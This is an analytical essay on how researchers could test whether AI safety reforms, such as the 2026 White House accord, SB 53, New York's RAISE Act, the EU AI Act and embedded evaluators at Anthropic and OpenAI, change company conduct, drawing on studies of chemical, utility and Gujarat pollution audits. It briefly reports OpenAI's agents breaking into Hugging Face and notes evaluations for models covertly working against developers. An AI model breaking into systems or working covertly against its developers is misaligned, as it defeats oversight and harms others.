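A low score is mainly relevant to the claim that a reform leaves a company's conduct unchanged. It is good evidence only if the promise applied to the company and the company would have had a reason to publish proof if it had kept the promise. Bug bounties usually meet both conditions, since a bounty attracts no reports if nobody knows about it. Eight of the 16 signatories scored zero on the White House commitment to offer them. Those zeros are better evidence of broken promises than the zeros for model-weight security, because a careful company might say nothing about its security.

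A low grade for a framework is more relevant to the claim that the industry reshapes reforms to suit itself, at least once a legislature has made the framework binding. Even then, the grade shows that the company's duties are weak but doesn't show whether the company weakened them.

High scores are weak evidence against the claim that companies' conduct stays unchanged, because a company may already have been doing what it promised. They are no evidence against the claim that the industry shapes the rules, because a company that helps to write an easy promise should score well on it.

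High scores could also support the third claim, that a reform relieves pressure for something stronger, if legislators cited them as a reason not to act. So far, the published grades have mostly been too low to be used that way. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the safety index, released in July 2026, as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Poor grades may increase the pressure for a law, though a news report doesn't show that they changed any legislator's mind.

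Of these, a rising score is potentially the best evidence that a reform changed conduct, provided that the questions, companies and sources of evidence stay the same. The score also has to measure conduct, because a company can raise a disclosure score by describing old work more fully. Even then, the whole industry might have improved for some other reason, so researchers need to compare the rise with the change in scores at companies outside the reform.

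Like SB 53, scoring a company against its own promises also rewards it for promising less. Suppose a company promises ten safety tests and carries out eight, for a score of 80 per cent. The next year it removes five tests from its policy and carries out the remaining five. Its score rises to 100 per cent, although it runs three fewer tests. Researchers can prevent this by keeping the original promises on the list being scored and marking the missing ones as withdrawn. Anthropic's general pledge to pause would then still appear, with the date the company dropped it.

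## Comparing organisations that adopt a reform with those that do not

Researchers studying other industries have often compared organisations that adopted a reform with similar ones that did not. They found that some reforms had no measurable effect, while others had substantial effects. There are far fewer AI companies to compare, so those studies may be more useful for predicting which AI reforms will work than for showing how to test them.

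### How the comparison works

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change among organisations that adopt a reform with the change among similar ones that do not. For example, if some factories join a safety programme and others don't, the method compares how much each group changes.

| | Accidents in the year before | Accidents in the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
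| Factories that joined | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Factories that did not join | 10 | 7 | −3 |

The factories that joined the programme had 2 fewer accidents, so they could truthfully advertise a 20 per cent fall. But accidents fell by 3 at the factories that did not join, so the estimated effect of the programme is −2 − (−3) = +1, meaning that accidents fell by one less at the factories that joined.

Researchers can attribute the extra accident to the programme only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it, which is called the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can observe what the adopters would have done without the programme, but researchers can check whether the two groups were changing by the same amount beforehand. Suppose that a year earlier accidents had fallen from 11 to 10 at the factories that later joined, and from 12 to 10 at the others. The future adopters were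 already improving by one accident less than the others, so the programme probably made no difference.

Comparing companies that join a voluntary programme with those that do not is often misleading because of self-selection. A factory that has already ordered safer machines may join because membership will cost it nothing extra, and the programme then appears to have caused improvements that came from the machines. If a factory with a bad record joins to protect itself from critics, as some may, the programme looks worse than it is. Random assignment solves this problem, and economists have used it with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, but a voluntary programme by definition lets companies choose whether to join.

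The comparison is also reliable only if the reform doesn't affect organisations that don't adopt it. If the factories outside the programme improve by copying the members' methods, the difference between the two groups shrinks, and the programme looks less effective than it is.

### A chemical industry programme without penalties

The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, when the industry was losing public support. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The programme required every member of the association to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices in total. The codes told companies to reduce their waste but not by how much. Companies assessed their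 own progress, and no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) followed about 1,500 chemical firms, with 3,606 plants, from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox used the toxic chemical releases that American plants must report to the government, and weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and branch of the industry.

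The firms that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and they polluted more than expected for plants like theirs. King and Lenox found no sign that membership made them improve faster. After the programme began, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points at firms outside it and by about 2 points at member firms. King and Lenox concluded that members were improving no faster than before. That is roughly true of whole firms but less true of individual plants, where the rate rose by about 13 points outside the programme and about 6 points inside it.

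King and Lenox rate the evidence that the programme made its members worse as weak. They had only three years of data from before it began, too little to show whether members and non-members had been following parallel trends. After 1990, members also improved more slowly relative to their sectors, but this result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for each firm's permanent characteristics. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, or used up the easy improvements sooner.

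Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, and King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by directing critics' attention to the firms that hadn't joined. If so, comparing members with non-members misses some of the good the programme did.

Later research suggests that the answer depends on what researchers measure. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published two studies of Responsible Care in 2013. One estimated that plants in the programme released about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants outside it. The other estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. Both results make commercial sense, because an explosion can destroy a company's own plant, while its neighbours bear much of the harm from its pollution. AI audits could likewise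 work for risks that are expensive for the company and fail for risks that fall mainly on other people. A study that measured only one kind of risk could therefore misjudge the reform.

### Early and late adopters

An average for all members can also hide differences between them. From 1995, American electric utilities could sign Climate Challenge agreements with the Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions by 2000. Each utility set its own target, faced no penalty for missing it, and could leave at any time. The industry wanted to avoid regulation, and the department wrote that "an effective voluntary effort may negate the need for legislation or regulation".

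In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009) compared 132 large utilities. Of these, 62 signed a voluntary agreement at or before an official ceremony in March 1995, 21 signed later and 49 never signed. As a group, the signers did not cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity significantly more than the non-signers. The early signers did, but the late signers did not.

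Early and late joiners already differed before they signed. Early joiners were more prominent, spent more on dealing with regulators, and tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws. They had also invested more in pollution controls. Late joiners had invested less in these controls than the utilities that never joined, which suggests that they joined more for the programme's reputation than for its results.

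To correct for self-selection, Delmas and Montes-Sancho first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, join late or stay out, using facts such as its state's politics and its membership of the trade association. They then used these probabilities, rather than the utilities' actual choices, to explain emissions. This works only if a state's politics affected emissions solely through the decision to join. A state with strong environmental politics could have pressed its utilities to cut emissions whether they joined or not, and the early joiners might have made the same cuts without the programme.

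The estimated effect is also too large to believe, though its direction is more credible. In the paper's worked example, a utility that emitted 0.69 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in 1996 would emit 0.204 tons in 2000 if it had joined early. That is a fall of 70 per cent, to about half of what an efficient gas-fired power station emits. The paper describes it as a relative decrease of 14.1 per cent, which seems to be the 70 per cent divided by five years.

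In the 1970s and 1980s, American companies adopted incentive plans that were supposed to tie chief executives' pay to long-term performance. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, found that early adopters were more likely to use the plans for that purpose, while later ones seemed to adopt them for legitimacy. With the 2023 White House commitments, by contrast, signing early seemed to matter little by itself.

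Researchers should therefore analyse the original six signatories of the 2026 accord separately from companies that join later. If Microsoft or AMD joins in 2028, after the accord has gained a good reputation, its signature may mean much less than one from September 2026. It could also mean more if the auditors have shown by then that they will publish bad news.

### Responsibility inside the company

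Some promises are so specific that a researcher can measure the gap between promise and practice without a comparison group. When a company announces a share buyback, it says how many of its own shares it may buy from investors. Investors usually like these announcements because they suggest managers are confident about the business and won't waste its spare cash. But the company has no obligation to buy any shares.

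Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied 412 large and medium-sized American companies between 1985 and 1991, and measured how many of the authorised shares each company bought in a given year. Companies were more likely to leave a plan on paper if the chief executive had a lot of power over the board. Westphal and Zajac judged that power by four facts:

- how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors
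- how many of the directors had joined the board after the chief executive took over
- whether the chief executive also chaired the board
- how much of the company's stock the directors owned

Companies were also more likely to leave a buyback unfinished if their leaders had learned, from their own past plans or from links with other boards, that a plan could bring approval without being carried out.

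An unfinished buyback isn't always symbolic, because the plans had no deadline and a company may stop buying when its share price rises or it needs the cash. The study also covers only companies that announced buybacks, so it can explain why some carried out their plans but not how many shares the companies would have bought without a formal plan.

Researchers can test this result on the White House accord, which relies on an independent committee of the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chairman, and he controls most of the shareholders' votes. Westphal and Zajac's findings predict a wider gap between policy and practice there than at a company whose directors could realistically dismiss its chief executive.

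Another of Westphal and Zajac's studies, *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), bears on the claim that a mild reform relieves pressure for a stronger one. Using data on more than 400 corporations over ten years, it found that investors reacted well even to executive incentive plans that companies adopted only symbolically. Their buyback study found that 54 per cent of the incentive plans had led to no grants of shares. Companies that adopted plans only symbolically were also less likely to adopt more substantive governance reforms. This is better evidence for the critics' third claim than anything yet available about AI, although the pressure came from shareholders, who may be easier to satisfy than a legislature after a serious accident.

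In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), the research on diversity programmes that Krieger and colleagues cited, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly tested the effect of making someone responsible for diversity. They combined annual workforce reports from 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002 with a survey of when each workplace had introduced diversity measures. They compared the mix of managers in workplaces before and after they introduced each measure, and used workplaces without the measure to estimate the general trend.

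Measures that gave particular people responsibility for results worked best. These included affirmative action plans with goals, full-time diversity staff and diversity committees. A committee raised the odds that a manager was a white woman by 19 per cent, a black woman by 27 per cent and a black man by 12 per cent. Because these are odds, the numbers of such managers rose by smaller percentages. If 20 of every 100 managers were white women, a 19 per cent increase in the odds would raise the number to about 23. Diversity training and diversity ratings in managers' performance reviews had the least effect. They and some other measures worked better in workplaces that had also made someone responsible for results.

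The study has weaknesses. Survey respondents had to remember when their workplace adopted a measure, sometimes decades earlier. A new boss who set up a committee might have promoted more women without it. A workplace could also improve its figures by giving junior employees managerial titles. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that organisations co-opt every reform. Employers under the same civil rights law adopted several measures that all looked progressive, and some of these measures changed who became a manager while others had very little effect.

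### Surveillance and threats

Naming someone inside a company as responsible may not be enough if nobody outside is watching. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offers lower penalties to companies that look for their own violations and report them. Short and Toffel asked which of the plants that committed to policing themselves in this way went on to comply better with the law.

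Plants were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, or if the plants had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. They were less likely to keep it if they had a poor compliance record.

The finding about threats need not contradict King and Lenox, who suggested after studying Responsible Care that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". A company that makes a promise to escape an immediate penalty may lose interest in keeping it once the threat has passed, whereas regular inspection makes it risky for any company to break a promise later. But regulators also tend to threaten plants that are already in trouble, so some of the difference may come from the plants rather than the threats. Short and Toffel's study is observational and can't completely separate the two.

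The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging example of self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran reactors created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of the institute, judged it highly successful. King and Lenox note that it had a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The institute also had fewer members than Responsible Care, and they competed less with one another, so we can't tell how much the regulator contributed to its success.

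King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, on clear and impartial compliance checks, and on a way to write new rules as circumstances change. No regulator will back the outside auditors promised under the 2026 accord.

Responsible Care changed after the early criticism. A spokesman says in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King cites a federal report as evidence that his research with Lenox directly helped to improve the programme. If that is right, the study that found little effect also helped to strengthen the reform, which supports Hirschman's complaint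 that people declare reforms futile before anyone has had time to correct them. But third-party verification is a change of procedure, and researchers would need a new comparison to show that it changed companies' conduct.

### Five or six companies

A few unusual firms may barely affect the results of a study of 1,500 chemical firms, but only about half a dozen companies in the United States build the most advanced AI models. Suppose one company in a group of five adopts outside audits and then improves more than the other four. If audits had no effect and each company was equally likely to adopt them, the adopter would still come first one time in five by luck. A permutation test uses this reasoning, and its p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme by luck. Researchers usually want a p-value of 0.05 or less, but with one adopter among five companies it cannot be lower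 than 0.20, however large the improvement.

With two adopters among six companies, there are 15 possible pairs, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/15.

| Companies | Adopters | Possible groups of adopters | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 2 | 15 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 4 | 70 | 0.01 |

When three of six companies adopt a reform, a comparison can just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, but only if every adopter improves more than every non-adopter. Self-selection weakens the comparison further, because companies are not equally likely to adopt a reform. A lack of statistical significance doesn't prove that a reform failed, since even a very effective reform might not produce a significant result with so few companies.

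Collecting more data from the same companies adds little independent evidence. Twenty models from one developer can't be counted as twenty separate cases, because they share the same managers, budget and rivals. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan assigned imaginary laws to American states at random and tested for effects on women's wages. The standard calculation found a significant effect in up to 45 per cent of trials, when it should have done so in 5 per cent, because it treated similar years from one state as separate evidence.

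The accord also lacks a good comparison group, because most of the leading American developers signed it. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign, but they work under different laws, and there is no reason to expect that their safety practices would have changed in the same way as the Americans' without the accord.

#### Synthetic control

When no single organisation is a good match for the adopter, researchers can sometimes build one from several others, a method called synthetic control. Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller used it in 2010 to study a large tobacco-control programme that California voters had approved in 1988. No other state resembled California closely, so they compared it with a weighted average of five states, mainly Utah, Nevada, Montana and Colorado. Cigarette sales in this "synthetic California" had closely followed California's before the programme.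 By 2000, annual sales in the real California were about 26 packs per person lower.

The same method applies to an invented example with three AI companies. Before a reform, company A tests each new model for 12 weeks, company B for 8 and company C for 16. The equally weighted average of B and C is also 12 weeks. After A alone adopts the reform, A tests for 15 weeks, B for 9 and C for 17. The average of B and C is now 13 weeks, so the estimated effect of the reform is two extra weeks of testing.

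A real study would need to match A over many periods, not just one, and AI companies have published comparable figures for only a few years, if at all. The method also works poorly for a company that was already at the top of its industry. If A had been testing for 20 weeks, no weighted average of 8 and 16 could have matched it. Anthropic has come first in several published rankings, so it would be hard to build a synthetic Anthropic from its competitors. The small number of companies also remains a problem. Abadie and his colleagues could test their result against 38 other states, whereas an AI researcher might have four other companies.

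#### Covered and uncovered models

Researchers can also compare models within a single company. SB 53 covers only models above its computing threshold, and most developers also release smaller ones. If a company starts to test its covered models more thoroughly while its testing of smaller models stays the same, the law is a plausible cause. The company has the same chief executive and competitors in both cases, so this comparison removes some of the largest differences between companies.

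A company can move its testers from models the law doesn't cover to models it does. Suppose that before the law it spends 100 hours testing a covered model and 60 testing an uncovered one, and that afterwards it spends 120 and 40. The difference-in-differences estimate is 20 − (−20), an increase of 40 hours, although the company still does 160 hours of testing in total. Researchers should therefore report the total as well as the estimate. The opposite error can occur if the company responds to the law by testing all its models more carefully, because the estimate will then be close to zero and the law will seem to have done nothing.

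Larger models may also need more testing because they are more dangerous, with or without a law. Comparing models just above and just below the threshold would reduce that problem, though there may be only two or three such models. A cluster of models just below the threshold would suggest that the company was designing them to avoid the law.

### State laws as natural experiments

Laws that start at different times in different places can sometimes serve as natural experiments, in which events outside a researcher's control determine which organisations a rule covers. SB 53 took effect in California in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and outside audits under Illinois's SB 315 begin in 2028. If each AI company operated in only one state, as a power station does, researchers could compare companies in California with those in New York during 2026, then see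 what changed once New York's law took effect.

Unfortunately, the same companies sell the same models in all three states. Before signing the RAISE Act in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Almost every company it covers in 2027 will therefore have been under California's law for a year.

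A company may also find it simpler to apply one policy everywhere than, for example, to train a safer version of a model only for users in New York. If a developer meets the strictest state's rule across the country, it will behave as well in states without a law as in states with one. A comparison between the states will then show no effect, even though the strictest law could be responsible for the developer's conduct in all of them.

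The laws are more useful where their requirements differ. California gives a developer 15 days to report most safety incidents, while New York will give it 72 hours. From 2027, a company may have to report the same incident to both states. If it usually reports to New York on the third day and to California on the fifteenth, each state's deadline probably determines when it reports there. If it reports to both on the third day, and used to report to California much later, it has probably adopted New York's rule for both. Either result would be good evidence that a law had changed the company's conduct, at least in how quickly it reports. Researchers would need the states to release the dates of the reports, but not necessarily their contents.

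Illinois could provide a test of a more important duty, the outside audits that California's legislators removed from SB 53. Its requirement starts in 2028, so researchers have time to record what companies do before then. They should start early, because companies often prepare for a law before it takes effect, as Deng and colleagues found. A study that used the last months of 2027 as its baseline could miss much of the change.

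The White House accord complicates this test. If its signatories hire their auditors on time, an auditor's presence at OpenAI in 2028 will be weak evidence of the Illinois law's effect. A developer that falls under the law but did not sign the accord would provide better evidence, as would a signatory that gave its auditor more access in 2028 than in 2027.

Researchers could also use the revenue threshold. California and New York look at a developer's revenue in the previous year, so a company that first passes $500 million in 2027 takes on the heavier duties in 2028. Fast-growing developers will cross the threshold at different times, and researchers could compare each one with companies of similar size that have not yet crossed it. A company already under the law would be a poor comparison, because the law might still be changing its conduct. The companies that cross will also be hiring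 more staff and building larger models, which could lead to more safety testing without any law. A clearer sign of the law's effect would be a duty that companies rarely take on voluntarily, such as sending the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. If several developers began doing this in the year the heavier duties first applied to them, and similar companies just below the threshold did not, growth alone would probably not explain the difference.

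## Measuring whether a reform changes incentives

A reform that gives a company its own reason to act safely should keep working after public attention moves elsewhere. To find out whether a reform has created such a reason, researchers can estimate what the company gains by breaking a rule and what it risks.

### When compliance pays

In the simplest model, a company complies when

*p* × *S* + *L* > *G*

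Here *p* is the chance of a sanction and *S* is its size. *L* is everything else the company expects to lose by breaking the rule, such as customers or staff, and *G* is what it gains by breaking it.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a company has a turnover of $40 billion and would gain $200 million by releasing a model without the required risk assessment. The maximum fine is $1.2 billion. If the company has nothing else to lose, it will comply only when the chance of the full fine is more than about 17 per cent (200 ÷ 1,200).

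The answer changes a great deal with the size of the fine and the other losses.

| Fine the company expects if caught | Other losses | Chance of the fine needed for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion | None | More than 17% |
| $1.2 billion | $80 million | More than 10% |
| $400 million | None | More than 50% |
| $150 million | None | Even certainty is not enough |

The last two rows matter because 3 per cent is the maximum, and the Commission must set a fine in proportion to the breach. California's SB 53 is much weaker by this measure. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the same $200 million gain would exceed the penalties for 199 violations.

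The Commission has had the power to impose these fines only since August 2026 and does not appear to have imposed one yet. The lack of fines is weak evidence about *p*, because cases can take years. Under the Digital Services Act, another EU law with fines based on turnover, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and issued its first fine, of €120 million, two years later.

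The model leaves out several things that could change a company's decision. A fine usually comes years after the gain. If the company discounts future money at 15 per cent a year, a $1.2 billion fine four years away is worth about $686 million today, and the chance of a fine needed to make compliance worthwhile rises from 17 to 29 per cent. The executive who approves the release may also have left before the fine is imposed. The gain depends on competitors too, since an early release is worth more if a rival is about to launch something similar. Other omissions favour compliance. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, which might cost it more than any fine, and some people obey the law regardless of the penalty.

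Nobody outside the company knows most of these numbers, and the company itself can only guess at *p*. The model is still useful because a reform that changes incentives has to change at least one of the four quantities, so a researcher can ask which ones and by how much. An outside auditor, for example, should raise *p* by making violations easier to discover, provided the auditor reports them.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

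*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when auditors' own incentives are changed.

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Under the original system, the plant chose and paid the auditor.

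The rules were strict on paper. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and a plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

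The researchers worked with the regulator and studied all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 of them to a new four-part system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old one.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
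3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

The engineers also made unannounced checks at some plants under the old system. At those plants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were only just below it. The new system reduced these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

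About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The incentive model would predict this, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

Both groups of plants faced the same legal limits and penalties. Under the reform, the regulator was more likely to receive an honest report, and plants responded by polluting less. The study measured both the incentive and the conduct it was meant to change, which few studies of any reform do. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that self-selection explains the result.

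The experiment can't separate the effects of its four parts, because the treated plants got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues do have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. But they argue that the parts depend on one another, since checking an auditor's readings does little good if a reputation for leniency still wins the auditor more customers. The new system didn't get more plants to submit audits, and roughly three in ten in each group submitted none. It's also much easier to repeat a measurement of pollution than one of a model's alignment.

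### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The Gujarat experiment suggests asking who chooses these evaluators, who pays them, who checks their work, and whether anyone acts on their reports.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which also acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic will pay the firm that evaluates it, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own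 independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. A good test of Anthropic's sincerity would be whether it pays into a pool and lets the pool's managers choose the evaluator.

The company's arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, is stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the team's six members have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction.

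METR takes no money from Anthropic or any other AI company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It depends on donors and public bodies, and in August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Anthropic therefore can't punish an unwelcome report by withholding a fee. But it could still refuse to renew METR's access, which would leave METR with little to report.

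Anthropic gives other evaluators weaker rights. It plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, is in that tier. Anthropic says it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review. That is a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives an evaluator a reason to be agreeable during its first review.

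Anthropic may have made a concession to reach these terms. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, quotes unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. One of these people said Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. If the account is right, METR bargained for a right that Anthropic had resisted, which would be hard to explain if Anthropic wanted evaluators only for show. But Amodei had already promised publicly that evaluators could publish "without editorial control", so the company may simply have returned to its original position after press attention.

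#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ.

- Apollo has a team of six for four months, and will study whether models could covertly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run.
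- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised in September. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence of its independence.

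The restrictions on talking to staff are more worrying. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and chooses which employees they may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors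 can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and an evaluator learns less from frightened staff whatever the reason for the dismissals.

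Apollo's four months of access is still a real increase. Outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. But because the pilot is short, OpenAI can let it end instead of dismissing an assessor that displeases it.

#### How the terms compare

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
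|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The plant | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | METR's donors and public funders | Varies; METR takes no company money |
| Who repeats the measurements | Nobody, as a rule | Independent engineers, unannounced | No announced system | No announced system |
| Who controls the report | Auditor, who depends on the plant for work | Auditor, whose pay depends on accuracy | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Varies; Apollo controls its findings, subject to redactions and limits on staff evidence |
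| Who can act on a bad report | The regulator | The regulator | Mainly Anthropic | Mainly OpenAI |

On payment, METR's position is closer to Gujarat's new system than to its old one. On everything else, the companies have kept more control than the plants did under the new system. They could cheaply fix part of this by letting a second evaluator repeat a random sample of the first one's tests. The gap in the last row is harder to fix without a law. Gujarat's plants cleaned up because the regulator could close them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

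METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI offers a comparison like the one in Gujarat, where the same auditors worked under two sets of rules. If METR publishes detailed criticism of Anthropic and only vague conclusions about OpenAI, the terms of access are a likely reason. But the models might also differ, and nobody will make unannounced checks at either company to establish the truth. METR has promised to describe the limits on its work at Anthropic. If it does the same for OpenAI, readers can at least see which questions each company kept it from answering.

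### Other signs of a changed incentive

Companies sometimes show that a rule is costly by staying just below the threshold at which it applies. French firms, for example, cluster just below 50 employees, the point at which additional labour rules apply. A cluster of models just below SB 53's computing threshold would likewise suggest that developers are avoiding the law's requirements.

In Gujarat, the emissions that auditors reported clustered just below the limit, while the true emissions were typically higher. A cluster in reported figures can therefore come from false reporting instead of real reductions. AI developers might also use similar amounts of computation because of their budgets or the number of chips they own. Researchers should check whether the cluster existed before the law, and whether models just above the threshold became rarer when the cluster appeared. The absence of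 a cluster doesn't prove that the law works either, since developers have little reason to avoid a rule that costs almost nothing to follow.

A legislature can make this kind of avoidance harder. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes basing most safeguards on recent trends in a model's risk measures, as some banking rules do, instead of on a single cut-off. A sudden jump in dangerous capability would still trigger stricter controls immediately. But without a cut-off, researchers would have no cluster to look for.

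#### Share prices

Investors' reactions can show how much they expect a rule to cost a company. In an event study, a researcher compares the change in a company's share price on the day of the news with the change expected from the wider market's movement. If a company worth $1 trillion falls by 3 per cent on a day when similar companies fall by 1 per cent, the unexplained drop is 2 per cent, or $20 billion.

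A drop in share price measures investors' beliefs, which may be wrong. If investors expected the law months before it passed, the price will hardly move when it passes, even if the law is very expensive for the company. A rise may mean investors think that the rule will have little effect, that it will hurt smaller competitors more, or that safer products will sell better. Investors can also reward appearances, as they did with the symbolic incentive plans that Westphal and Zajac studied. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when they signed the White House accord, so an event study of the signing would have to leave out two of the companies that matter most.

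#### Safety staff and budgets

A company that takes a rule seriously will probably spend money on it, but the amount can be misleading. Suppose a company doubles its safety budget from $50 million to $100 million while its spending on new models rises from $1 billion to $4 billion. Its safety spending has fallen from 5 per cent of model spending to 2.5 per cent. A company can also enlarge its safety team on paper by renaming other jobs. For example, engineers who stop a chatbot from insulting customers may move from "product quality" to "safety" without changing their work.

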